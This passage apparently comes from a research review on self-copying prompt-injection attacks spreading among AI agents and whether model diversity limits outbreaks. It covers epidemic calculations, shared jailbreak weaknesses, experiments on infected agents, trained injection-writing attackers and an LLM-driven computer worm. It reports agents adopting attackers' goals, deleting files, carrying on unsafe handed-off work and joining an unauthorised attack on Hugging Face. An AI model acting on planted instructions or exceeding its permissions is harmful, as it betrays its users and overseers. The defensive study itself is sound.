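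Weaker refusals, rather than shared weaknesses, could also explain the lower numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count a model as already broken if it answers the plain harmful request, so a pool whose models refuse less needs fewer attacks. Angell and others found that training on another model's answers can weaken refusals. The first round of training fits this explanation. The medium pool's original models had no safety training to lose and barely changed, while the large pool's models had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and changed more. The medium pool's sharp fall in the second round is harder to explain without knowing how well its models refused by then. A comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher would help separate the two effects.

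The researchers also argue for shared weaknesses using a pool of ten models, where training on DeepSeek-R1's traces lowered SAR for an 85% target by 15.0% but lowered the models' individual robustness by only 5.3%. The digit experiment is better evidence, because individual robustness hardly changed there. When individual robustness does fall, the number of attacks needed can fall faster even if the models fail independently. Suppose each new attack has a 25% chance of breaking each remaining model. Breaking nine models out of ten then takes about 7.2 attacks on average. If individual robustness falls by 5.3%, from 75% to 71%, the average drops to about 6.1, a fall of 15%.

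Readable attacks matter more for contagion than optimised strings, but the evidence on them is thinner. The researchers tested attacks that rewrite the whole request in ordinary language, and report the same trend. However, when they compared the Claude-trained models with their originals, they chose the requests separately for each group, 25 for the originals and 22 for the trained models, so some of the difference could come from the choice of requests.

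### What D and SAR leave out

SAR gives every model the same weight, so it does not change if one model runs 40% of all agents. It also treats each attack as either working or failing, and assumes an attacker who can optimise against the whole pool at once. D accounts for usage shares and the probability that an attack works, but it cannot distinguish several strains that each work on a few models from one strain that works on all of them.

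Suppose that three equally used models are each susceptible to two strains. In one population, each pair of models has a strain that works only on that pair. In another, one strain works on all three models, and each model also has a strain that works only on it. In both populations, for any two models, half of the strains that work on one also work on the other, so D is 1.5. An attacker needs two strains to reach every model in the first population but only one in the second. If ca is 1.2, every strain in the first population has an R0 of 0.8 and dies out, while the universal strain in the second has an R0 of 1.2 and can spread.

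SAR detects this difference, but one strain is enough to cause an outbreak, so the total number of attacks does not determine whether one happens. If agents copy a strain word for word and it works either fully on a model or not at all, it can cause an outbreak only if the susceptible fraction is above 1/(ca), which is again 24% when ca is 4.2. The most useful single figure would therefore be the largest share of agents that any one attack can infect. The greedy search already looks for the broadest attack first, so researchers could calculate this figure by weighting each model by its usage.

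In the medium pool, breaking half of the original models took only 1.2 strings on average. If people used those six models equally, and if a string that worked also copied itself with a = 0.84 and c = 5, covering half of them would give an R0 of 2.1. These strings only had to produce a harmful answer, so the result measures how widely one attack can work, not how an outbreak would go.

### Which models agents use

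Calculating D and the share covered by one attack requires usage data, but no public source counts agents by model. The closest substitute is data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to models from many companies. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek's models received 26.5% of requests, the second-largest developer's 20.1%, OpenAI's 18.5%, Z.ai's 10.7% and Anthropic's 5.5%. The inverse of the sum of squared shares gives about 6.1 effective developers.

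If each developer's models shared every weakness with one another and none with other developers' models, DeepSeek's share would be just above the 24% limit, and R0 would be 1.1. The assumption that a developer's models share every weakness is too strong for models of different sizes and generations. On the other hand, DeepSeek's share of requests leaves out products that other companies have built on its models.

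The effective number also depends on how OpenRouter separates models. Its ten most-used models in the thirty days to late October included two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Weighted by tokens processed, the effective number is 7.1 if all ten models count as independent and 5.1 if the two DeepSeek versions count as one. The third most-used model, Space Bunny Alpha, came from a developer that had not revealed its identity. If that model were also a close relative of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and were counted with the two versions, the effective number would be 3.6.

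The mix of models also changes quickly. The newer DeepSeek version, dated 17 October, was already the most-used model in the latest week, with twice the traffic of the version it was replacing. A measured susceptible fraction could be too high or too low within a month.

OpenRouter's figures cover only traffic that goes through its service, and count requests or tokens instead of users. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* rearranged its data from April 2026 for 30 applications. The effective number of developers depends heavily on the unit:

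| Unit | Largest developer | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Xiaomi, 17% | 8.5 |
| Applications in which its model is the most used | Anthropic, 20% | 7.8 |
| Money spent | Anthropic, 62% | 2.4 |

None of these three figures measures the share of agents that a strain would encounter. Token counts give too much weight to agents that process long documents, and spending gives too much weight to expensive models. The true share could lie outside the range of these figures.

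Finished products show less variety than developers' traffic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Apart from those of Chinese developers, nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Nine of the 30, mostly business products, let users choose between model providers. Buying several of these agents from different vendors may therefore add little diversity. The index left out specialised products such as coding-only agents, and it describes which models each product can run on, not how many people use it.

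Data on agents that read each other's messages are even poorer. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) searched the self-introductions of 10,465 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for model names. It found none in 6,696 of them, and another 2,359 named only OpenClaw, the program the agents ran in. Of the roughly 1,290 agents that named a model family, 1,014 named Claude, which gives an effective number of 1.6. But the agents that named a family are only 12% of those that introduced themselves and under 1% of all registered agents. Depending on what the others ran, Claude's share of the 10,465 could be anything from 10% to 97%, so these data can't show whether it exceeds an outbreak limit of 24%.

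### Undisclosed bases

Even complete usage data would not show which products share a base model, and some companies have not disclosed this at launch. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Only after users noticed references to Kimi did Cursor confirm that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5, the successor, started from the same open weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

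Several national models have a similar history. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, launched HUMAIN M3 in September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model", according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). After readers noticed that it was exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, the person who had announced it confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on that model. The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March, and within hours developers found DeepSeek named in its configuration file. Huxiu also reports that at least three of the five finalist teams in South Korea's national AI project used Chinese models.

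Other companies openly name the model they build on. Harvey, which sells AI tools to more than 1,300 law firms and other organisations, built its legal model Tenet on Kimi K3 (爱范儿, *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」*, 2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes building on Chinese models as a trend among prominent American developers. A law firm's agent and a programmer's agent can therefore have more in common than their brands suggest, although Tenet and Composer start from different generations of Kimi.

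A shared base model does not determine how many weaknesses products have in common. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The experiments on inherited jailbreaks involved far less additional training, so Composer 2 may have lost more of its base model's weaknesses than the products in those experiments did. Nobody has published a transfer test between Composer and Kimi.

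Even a few hidden relationships between models can affect whether a strain spreads. In the ten-product example, R0 rises from 0.65 to 1.05 if three products share an undisclosed base. Anyone relying on the companies' own descriptions would calculate 0.65 and wrongly conclude that a strain could not spread.

One test for such relationships, from *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), compares models' weights. It recognised fine-tuned and compressed descendants, but it grouped distilled models with independently trained ones because distillation does not copy the teacher's weights. The test also needs access to the weights, which companies selling a model as a service rarely give.

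*Stemma* (2026) needs only a suspect model's output text and the possible source model's next-word probabilities. It assumes that the company has not adapted its service to evade the test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for all of a model's ancestors at once, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, but its experiments used models of at most 3 billion weights. These tests could show which products to group into lineages, but researchers would still have to try the same self-copying attacks on both models in each pair to fill in the similarities in D.

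## Outbreak experiments in populations of AI agents

Most of the infection probabilities in the earlier calculations came from tests of single agents or short chains. A few experiments have released an attack among many agents and recorded which ones it reached. These experiments test whether agents read, adopt, save and copy an attack often enough to cause an outbreak. Few of them try the attack on models it was not built for, which is necessary to show whether model diversity would slow an outbreak.

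Wu and colleagues describe two early examples from 2024. In *Agent Smith*, researchers placed an adversarial image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population, and it spread as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* used text that copied itself between communicating agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that such attacks relied on memory systems that store incoming text and images exactly, so the software copied the attack and no agent had to be persuaded to pass it on. Adversarial images often fail on models other than the one they were optimised for, so an attack like *Agent Smith* probably needs a population in which nearly all agents run the same model. Attacks that use readable text depend less on this uniformity.

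### An attack carried by shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* studies assistants that cannot message each other. Each person in a simulated group has an assistant with its own private memory, and the only link between assistants is the files their users exchange. The attack starts in one document. An assistant that reads it may save the attacker's goal, along with an instruction to pass the goal on, and later write both into a new file for its user. The attack can then spread when another person's assistant reads that file.

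The researchers built 36 of these groups. Half were workplaces, such as customer support teams, and half were social or household groups. Each had 3 to 12 people and ran for 10 to 20 time steps. The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false belief about the user's favourite drink to making the assistant run the attacker's software. All assistants ran in OpenClaw, and the researchers ran every group twice with each of four models.

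| Model | Agents that saved the goal | Agents that also saved how to pass it on | Runs with a chain of at least two agents | Runs with a chain of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

The third column matters more for an outbreak than the second, because an agent that keeps the goal but loses the instruction may not infect anyone. The share of agents that saved the goal also depended on what the goal was. When the researchers used only security-critical goals, such as bypassing a security control or falsifying a financial record, the share fell to 27% for Luna and 32% for Kimi, but only to 83% and 91% for the other two models.

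The attack used a web service run by the attacker. An infected assistant wrote the goal and the instruction into a new file and sent it to the service, which added a clean copy of the full attack. This prevented the gradual loss of wording that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages. A version without the service, tested only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fully infected 21% of agents, and 12% of runs produced a chain of three. It failed mainly because infected assistants left the attack out of the documents they wrote, omitting it from 32% at the first step of the chain and about 65% at the next two. The two versions used different models and separately developed attacks, so the web service may not explain the whole difference.

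In the main experiment, assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal at rates from 69% for Luna to 100% for DeepSeek. But only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Infected GPT-OSS and DeepSeek assistants put the goal into about 85% of their new documents, and Luna and Kimi assistants did so about half as often. The models therefore differed more in how often they spread the goal than in how often they adopted it, which an ordinary prompt-injection test would miss.

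### Reproduction numbers among thirty agents

The researchers also built three larger groups, each with 30 agents and three poisoned documents, and ran each group once per model for up to 60 time steps. The attack reached 60–80% of Luna agents, 77–97% of Kimi agents and 90–100% of agents running the other two models. The researchers traced each infection to the document that probably caused it, which let them estimate how many others each infected agent went on to infect.

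| Model | Agents infected by step 15 | Average number each of them infected | Average for agents infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The later values are lower mostly because fewer clean agents remained. The early values are rough. For example, Kimi's average would be about 1.4 without one agent that infected 19 others. The early values probably also underestimate R0 in a large population. The three groups had 90 agents in total, and each agent could be infected only once, so the 30 early GPT-OSS infections could have caused at most three new ones each on average, however contagious the strain was.

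*AgentWorm* had to assume a value for c, but it can be measured in these runs. Across the 12 runs, the average agent wrote documents that 3.6 other agents read. With c = 3.6, the critical value of t is 28%. The early R0 averaged 1.66 across all four models, so an infected agent had about a 0.46 chance of ever infecting a given reader. If half of the agents ran a second model, and the strain crossed between models a fifth as easily as it spread within one, R0 under random mixing would be 1.66 × (1 + 0.2)/2, or about 1.0. Two models could then almost stop the outbreak, whereas dozens would be needed with the hundred contacts per infection in *AgentWorm*'s projection. If the true R0 is well above 1.66, two models would not be enough.

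A few agents caused most of the transmission, except among Luna agents, none of which infected more than three others. The three agents that infected the most others (19, 16 and 12) were each the most widely read in their run. Agents with many readers also caught the attack earlier, but mainly because they had earlier and more frequent turns. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of the rest were eventually infected. Because nearly all agents in both groups were infected, these percentages cannot show which group was more exposed.

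A single document could keep an outbreak going. One document in a DeepSeek run directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the agents they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, the first assistant to read a poisoned document resisted it, but three others later read it and adopted the goal. Those three infections led to 25 of the run's 28 infections.

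This complicates the definition of c as the number of agents an infected agent reaches before somebody cleans it. A document keeps reaching other agents after its author's memory is clean, and it can reinfect the author. To shorten an infection, operators would have to remove the documents too.

Luna also shows some signs of lasting resistance. Of the 17 agents that read a document known to be infected and never adopted the goal, 15 ran Luna, and one of those 15 had read six infected versions. At Luna's usual adoption rate of 69%, six independent readings would all fail to cause adoption about once in a thousand times. Either some Luna agents resist consistently, or the versions were so similar that the readings were not independent.

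### Four strains, each on its own model

Every run in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model and an attack optimised for it. An AI agent proposed versions of the attack, tried them on practice groups and revised them. It needed 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B, 372 for Kimi-K2.6, 932 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4,002 for Luna. Calls to the model under attack cost between $2 and $199 per search. The researchers also began a search against Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 trial runs because of the cost.

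The results therefore describe four different strains, each in the population it suits best. They help estimate the within-model entries of the next-generation matrix, but not the between-model entries. For example, the strain that reached 98% of DeepSeek agents might infect nearly all Kimi agents or none.

Agents running the same model may not be equally susceptible. During the search, the same attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave different results depending on which company hosted the model, so the researchers kept searching until they found a version that worked more consistently. Counting every agent that runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro as susceptible could therefore overstate how far a less thoroughly tested strain would spread.

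### Persuading agents to pass on an idea

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested attacks on models the attacks were not developed for, using two settings. In the first, one attacker-controlled agent sends messages to five others working on a shared programming project. In the second, agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose all memory of the conversation, so the attack survives only if the newly attacked agent has saved it in a file. Each newly infected agent then meets a clean one, in a chain of up to ten meetings.

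Some attacks promoted an idea, such as whale conservation or the dominance of AI over people. Others called for an action, ranging from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. A separate model, usually Kimi K2.5, wrote many versions of each attack, and the researchers kept those that spread best on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. They then tried the best versions on other models:

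| Model | AI-dominance idea, developed on Gemini 3 Flash | Action attacks, developed mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

One test cannot establish that a model is immune. GPT-5.4 agents completely resisted the harmful idea, but attacks developed on another company's smaller model spread among them about as well as among agents running the smaller model.

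Sonnet 4.6 resisted action attacks even when the researchers wrote them into the first agent's own standing instructions. The agent deleted the attack and warned the agent it met. The researchers also failed to develop a new attack against Sonnet, even one that called for a harmless action. Harmless ideas did spread among Sonnet agents in the programming team, as they did with every other model tested there. But the attacker's agent could message all the others directly in that setting, so an idea could become widespread without any newly infected agent passing it on. The result shows that Sonnet adopts harmless ideas, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet would pass them along a long chain of agents.

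The evidence for Sonnet's immunity also comes from a narrow range of attacks. Of the successful attacks that the researchers examined, 93% used the language of formal protocols and 99% appealed to consciousness, memory or survival. Models other than Kimi wrote in a similar style when given the same task. A model trained to distrust such language could resist nearly all of these attacks and still be vulnerable to one written differently.

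### Predicting a mixed population from single-model runs

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared models one at a time, so their results do not directly show how often an infected agent running one model infects an agent running another. However, they recorded whether each failed infection was due to the sender or the recipient, which makes it possible to predict that rate.

When the action attack was in an agent's main instruction file, the agent infected 55% of those it met. It made a proper attempt to pass the attack on in 77% of meetings, and 71% of those attempts succeeded. About 12% of infected agents had saved the attack in another file, and these infected only 17% of those they met, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Across both groups, the average infection rate was about 50% per meeting, so the attack can spread if each infected agent meets more than two clean ones.

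Suppose that an agent running model i passes a strain on with probability uᵢ, and that an agent running model j adopts it with probability vⱼ, whichever model the other agent runs. The infection probability from i to j is then uᵢvⱼ, and the next-generation matrix gives

R0 = c × (s₁u₁v₁ + s₂u₂v₂ + …),

where s₁ is the share of agents running model 1, and so on. Each product uᵢvᵢ is the infection probability in a population that runs only model i. If the assumption holds, researchers can therefore predict R0 in a mixed population by testing the same strain in several single-model populations.

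For example, suppose half of the agents run a model with an infection probability of 0.5 and the rest are immune, as Sonnet 4.6 was to the action attacks. R0 is then 0.25 × c, so each infected agent would have to meet more than four others for the infection to spread, instead of more than two if every agent ran the susceptible model. The results of *Share-Borne AI Virus* cannot be combined in this way because each model faced a different strain.

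The assumption could fail if agents trust messages written in their own model's style more than other messages, which would make spread between models harder than predicted. It could also fail if agents rewrite the strain, so that what the recipient reads depends on which model sent it.

### Messages that change as they spread

In the chains of meetings, ideas often changed while the infection rate stayed the same. An attack that promoted American dominance told agents that they depended on American technology. After several meetings, agents were passing on a concern about the stability of the Linux systems they ran on and no longer mentioned America. An attack about the rights of AI systems lost its claims about rights but kept its invitation to join a chain of minds.

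Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two causes. Agents merged the attack with their existing instructions, and each one reworded it, often making it milder. The most stable attacks avoided this by including a request to be copied exactly. With such requests, the infection rates of the action attacks fell slightly at the second meeting and then stayed roughly constant.

This matters for transfer between models because a transfer rate describes an unchanged attack. A strain that has passed through twenty agents may be quite different from the one researchers tested. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to be harder to preserve in a more varied population. That would protect people against the attacker's original goal, but it might not slow the spread, since the diluted versions in their tests were just as contagious. In longer runs, they found some evidence that selection favours versions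 that spread better.

### A short warning

A one-paragraph warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped the action attacks almost completely. It told the agent to be wary of requests to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. Some warned agents also persuaded infected agents to remove the attack, so in an epidemic model the warning raises the recovery rate as well as lowering the infection probability.

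The researchers then tried to develop attacks that would overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 versions over 15 generations. None spread beyond the first agent, and the best reached that agent only about 5% of the time. The warning may work well because it targets a request to be copied, which these attacks needed. But this search used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and was small compared with the 4,002 trial runs needed to find a spreading attack for Luna.

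A defence tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses the same weakness. A classifier checks an assistant's memory for instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. In the main test, it flagged all 104 infected memories, but also 4 of 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions. It usually missed false beliefs saved without any instruction, though these are much less likely to spread.

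Agents without a task or a defined role were also easier to infect. Agents with work to do often focused on it and failed to pass the attack on. Telling agents that their contacts came from a social network made them more suspicious and lowered infection rates considerably.

### Public posts and real networks

On a shared forum, c grows with the population, but when Papadopoulos and colleagues tested attacks on a local copy of the social network Moltbook, the larger audience did not raise R0 because the infection probability fell too far. The attack had to travel through posts, and the method that had produced successful attacks for private messages failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When one agent did adopt an attack, its own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, combined the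 message with a conventional malicious program that overwrote the agent's instructions.

The researchers also searched the real Moltbook for outbreaks, using 1.4 million posts from before mid-March 2026. After removing a spam campaign that made up half of the posts, they found about 2,000 posts, by roughly 400 authors, that tried to start something that would copy itself. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at regular intervals wrote most of the messages. Some other agents followed the instructions and reposted the text, but the reposts ended when the seven accounts stopped. The attack infected some agents directly, but there was no sign that those agents infected others, so its reproduction number was probably well below 1.

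Activity around one mock religion lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though human owners who took an interest in it may have caused part of this. The search started from a list of suspicious phrases, so it would have missed attacks that didn't use them and perhaps versions that had changed a lot from the original.

Self-copying attacks can also arise without anyone designing them to spread. OpenAI reported such attacks in September 2026 in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to the summary in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, injections that copied themselves into emails, files and chains of Slack messages emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, and OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. The summary covers only OpenAI's own models, so it does not show whether these injections would work on other developers' models.

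An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to recognise contagion in real systems. According to the investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents may have recruited one another through the board, but Wu and colleagues note that they could also have found it independently or received similar information in their tasks. Without records of which agents read what before acting, nobody can calculate a reproduction number for the incident.

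### Unsafe work handed to another model

RogueHandoff-20 is a set of 20 scenarios in which Wu and colleagues told agents to continue another agent's unsafe work. It comes closest to testing contact between different models. A modified Qwen3.8-27B wrote all the unsafe records. The table shows how often each recipient carried out the prohibited action.

| Recipient | Asked directly | Given the unsafe record |
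|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, the model that wrote the records | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20% | 55% |

Two other services accepted the records only in a modified text format. Harm on these services rose from 60% to 100% with another version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 21% to 53% with a model offered as GPT-5.5.

An agent can therefore adopt unsafe work that a different company's model began. Qwen also complied with most direct requests, so its high rate does not show that a model is more likely to act on its own writing. To measure the effect of sharing a model, researchers would need to give every recipient the same records from several models.

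A concrete action that the previous agent was about to take seems to transfer most easily to the next agent. The researchers cut some records short and gave them to GLM-5.3-Flash. It did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete command, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm with any shortened record, but it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time or left the task unfinished rather than refusing.

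RogueHandoff-20 covers a single hand-off, so it measures how often recipients adopt unsafe work but not how often they pass it on. With five contacts per infection, the critical value of t is 20%. At the adoption rates of the five recipients other than Qwen, t would reach that value if between 20% and 50% of adopters passed the unsafe work on, depending on the recipient.

### A new framework is not a new model

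Two agents can differ in their model, their framework (the program around the model, such as OpenClaw), or both. The framework determines which files the model reads at the start of a session, when the agent runs, and what the agent is allowed to do. For a strain to infect an agent, the framework must save the attack and show it to the model again, and the model must follow it.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested the first of these barriers. They used three open-source frameworks, which they do not name because the developers are still fixing the flaws. After one message from the attacker, the attack passed through a chain of three agents in each framework without further human action. It also completed a three-step chain from one framework to another through a shared messaging channel. Unlike AgentWorm's test on Hermes Agent, these tests did not require adapting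 the attack to each framework.

This experiment does not show that the worm can spread from one model to another. Zha and Wang report separate success rates of 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not give the number of trials. They also do not state which model each framework was running when the worm crossed between them, so both may have been running the same one.

The susceptible fraction depends on whether a strain needs a particular framework as well as a particular model. Suppose that 60% of agents use one framework, 50% use one model, and the two choices are independent. A strain that needs both can infect 30% of agents. If it needs only the model, it can infect 50%, and adding more frameworks will not lower that figure.

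A framework can also change how susceptible a model appears. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an attack spread much better from a file the framework loaded automatically than from files the agent had to open itself. In Zha and Wang's tests, models obeyed an attack more often when the framework presented it as part of the user's message than when in the standing instructions. A fair test of transfer between models would therefore keep the framework fixed and change only the model.

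### The missing experiment

None of these 2026 experiments reports an outbreak in a population known to run a mixture of models.

| Experiment | Attack tried on a model other than its source | Models within one population |
|---|---|---|
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | No | One |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Yes | One |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Two, for a single hand-off |
| Zha and Wang | Not stated | Not stated |

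The 30-agent groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would suit such an experiment. Their schedules are fixed, so researchers could run the same group once with model A, once with model B, and several times with the two models assigned to agents at random. The strain would have to be the same in every run. Researchers could estimate all four infection probabilities directly by recording which model wrote each infectious document and which model read it. They could then check whether the formula based on sending and adopting predicts R0 in the mixed runs.

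Several runs of each kind would be necessary because a single widely read agent can cause most of the infections in a group of 30. The outcome of one mixed run could therefore depend mainly on which model that agent used.

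## Adaptive attackers and the case for one well-defended model

Such an experiment would keep the strain fixed, like the earlier calculations of how many models it takes to stop an outbreak. Most of those calculations also treat all models as equally robust. Both assumptions can fail, because attackers can write new attacks when they meet new models, and adding models to a population may introduce weak ones.

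### A model trained to write attacks

An attack text can transfer from one model to another, but so can the ability to write attack texts. Where the ability transfers better than the texts do, a measured transfer rate understates what an attacker can achieve. *Climbing the Hill* tested this by training the small model Qwen3-4B to write prompt injections. The attacker model earned a reward whenever the target agent carried out the planted task. For each case it wrote a batch of injections and learned from the difference between those that worked and those that failed. If each injection works with probability s, a batch of K contains both kinds with probability

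1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If each attack in a batch of ten succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success is 65% when s is 0.1 but only 1% when s is 0.001. Against a very robust target, nearly every batch fails completely and gives the attacker model nothing to learn from.

The researchers got round this by training the attacker against increasingly robust targets, first GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. The final attacker succeeded against Terra in 18% of single attempts and in 45% of cases within ten attempts. Training against Terra from the start gave a 0% success rate, and going straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra gave 1.6% within ten attempts. Skill gained only on weak models helped little against strong ones, just as attack texts from weak models rarely worked on robust ones in the competitions.

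The researchers then tested the attacker, without further training, on six models not used in its training. They compared it with the benchmark's standard injection, which is a fixed text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Target | Fixed text, one attempt | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
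| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 6.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 3.6 | 49.0 | 87.1 |

Before training, the same attacker model had succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases on any of these targets within ten attempts.

These figures do not cleanly separate the two kinds of transfer. The attacker model received the user's task and the attacker's goal but no information about the target, so it wrote the same sort of text for all six models. Many of those texts might have worked unchanged on several models, but the researchers did not replay them. A further test gives better evidence that the attacker's skill transfers. More training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its success rate on that model from 14% to 62% per attempt. Training the original Qwen model against a robust target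 from the start had failed, so the skill acquired on OpenAI's models gave the attacker a starting point for learning to attack Meta's.

For an outbreak, the average over the six models matters most. If people used them equally, a single attempt by the trained attacker would succeed 28% of the time. With five contacts per infection, such attacks could spread if at least 70% of the agents that adopted one then passed on attacks that worked equally well. The fixed text succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, far too rarely to spread. A researcher who tested only the fixed text would conclude that these six models share almost no weakness.

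The trained attacker had advantages that a strain would usually lack. It knew what each user had asked the agent to do, and it ran on the researchers' own computers, so no infected agent had to reproduce its skill. However, it had trained only on tasks involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 48% of attempts on such tasks but in 2% on shopping tasks. Its overall success rate was 21.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed in 91% of cases, but the measured figure was 47.3%, so GPT-6-Luna resisted reliably in many cases.

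### A worm that devises a separate attack for each machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-copying program that works out its attack after finding its target. The worm attacks computers, not AI models. It uses a language model to examine each machine, look for a weakness, devise a way in and install a new copy. The language model was an openly available one from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

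The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated household and office devices. They repeated this 15 times, for seven days each, without human help after the start. On average, the worm found the right weakness on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies had seven generations.

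Single attempts to take control succeeded 44% of the time, and errors in the attack code usually caused the failures. Other copies of the worm made up for this by returning to the same machine with new plans. The worm also gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the language model's training had ended, because the researchers let it look up published advisories.

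A worm built for one flaw, as Code Red was, could have infected only the machines with that flaw. The network's variety gave much less protection against this worm, which did not need two machines to share a weakness. But the test favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted and none ran active defences. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, so the results do not give a reproduction number.

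The experiment does not show that a worm could work out a new attack for each AI model it meets. An intruder on a computer can look up known flaws and check whether a command worked, while an agent that ignores a planted instruction may not reply to the sender. But the effect on the susceptible fraction also applies to AI models. The fraction depends only on which models people use if the strain is fixed, but if an attacker keeps revising its methods, the fraction also depends on how long the attacker tries and how much it can spend.

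### What diversity costs an attacker

Diversity can still make an outbreak harder to cause. Suppose again that ten models are equally common, that c is 5, and that a strain infects agents running its own model with probability 0.84 and no others. R0 is then 0.42. Even if the strain infected every agent it reached that ran that model, R0 would be only 0.5. To get R0 above 1, the attacker has to make the strain work on at least three of the ten models, or on at least 24 if there are a hundred.

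Developing the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* was substantially more expensive for GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.6 than for the other models, so a sensible attacker would start with the others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of a pool of models. Both the expense and the number of attacks fall if an attacker can reuse what it learned on one model, as the trained attacker did with Muse-Spark.

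When attacks already transfer to some extent, an attacker may need only a small improvement. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study agents that spread a compromise through a random network, and treat the distance from the threshold as a security margin. If R0 is below 1, the attacker has to raise the infection probability everywhere by the proportion

(1 − R0)/R0.

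This is an increase of two thirds at an R0 of 0.6, but only 4% in the earlier example of eight equally used models, where R0 is 0.96. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, conclude that varied models raise the attacker's cost, but that an attacker with a large enough budget can overcome them.

The results of the 2026 prompt-injection competition are consistent with the idea that a model's defenses affect how many attempts a successful attack takes, but don't stop persistent attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and that the rate did not fall as the competition went on. However, participants could reuse an attack that had already worked, so this does not prove that they kept finding new weaknesses.

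### When the added model is weaker

Diversity can also make matters worse without any change in the strain. Suppose that all agents run one robust model, on which a strain has an infection probability of 0.05. With five contacts, R0 is 0.25 and the strain dies out quickly. Now replace half of the agents with agents running a weak model. The infection probability is 0.84 between weak agents, 0.60 from a robust agent to a weak one, and 0.02 from a weak agent to a robust one. The next-generation matrix is:

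| One infected agent running | infects, among robust agents | infects, among weak agents |
|---|---|---|
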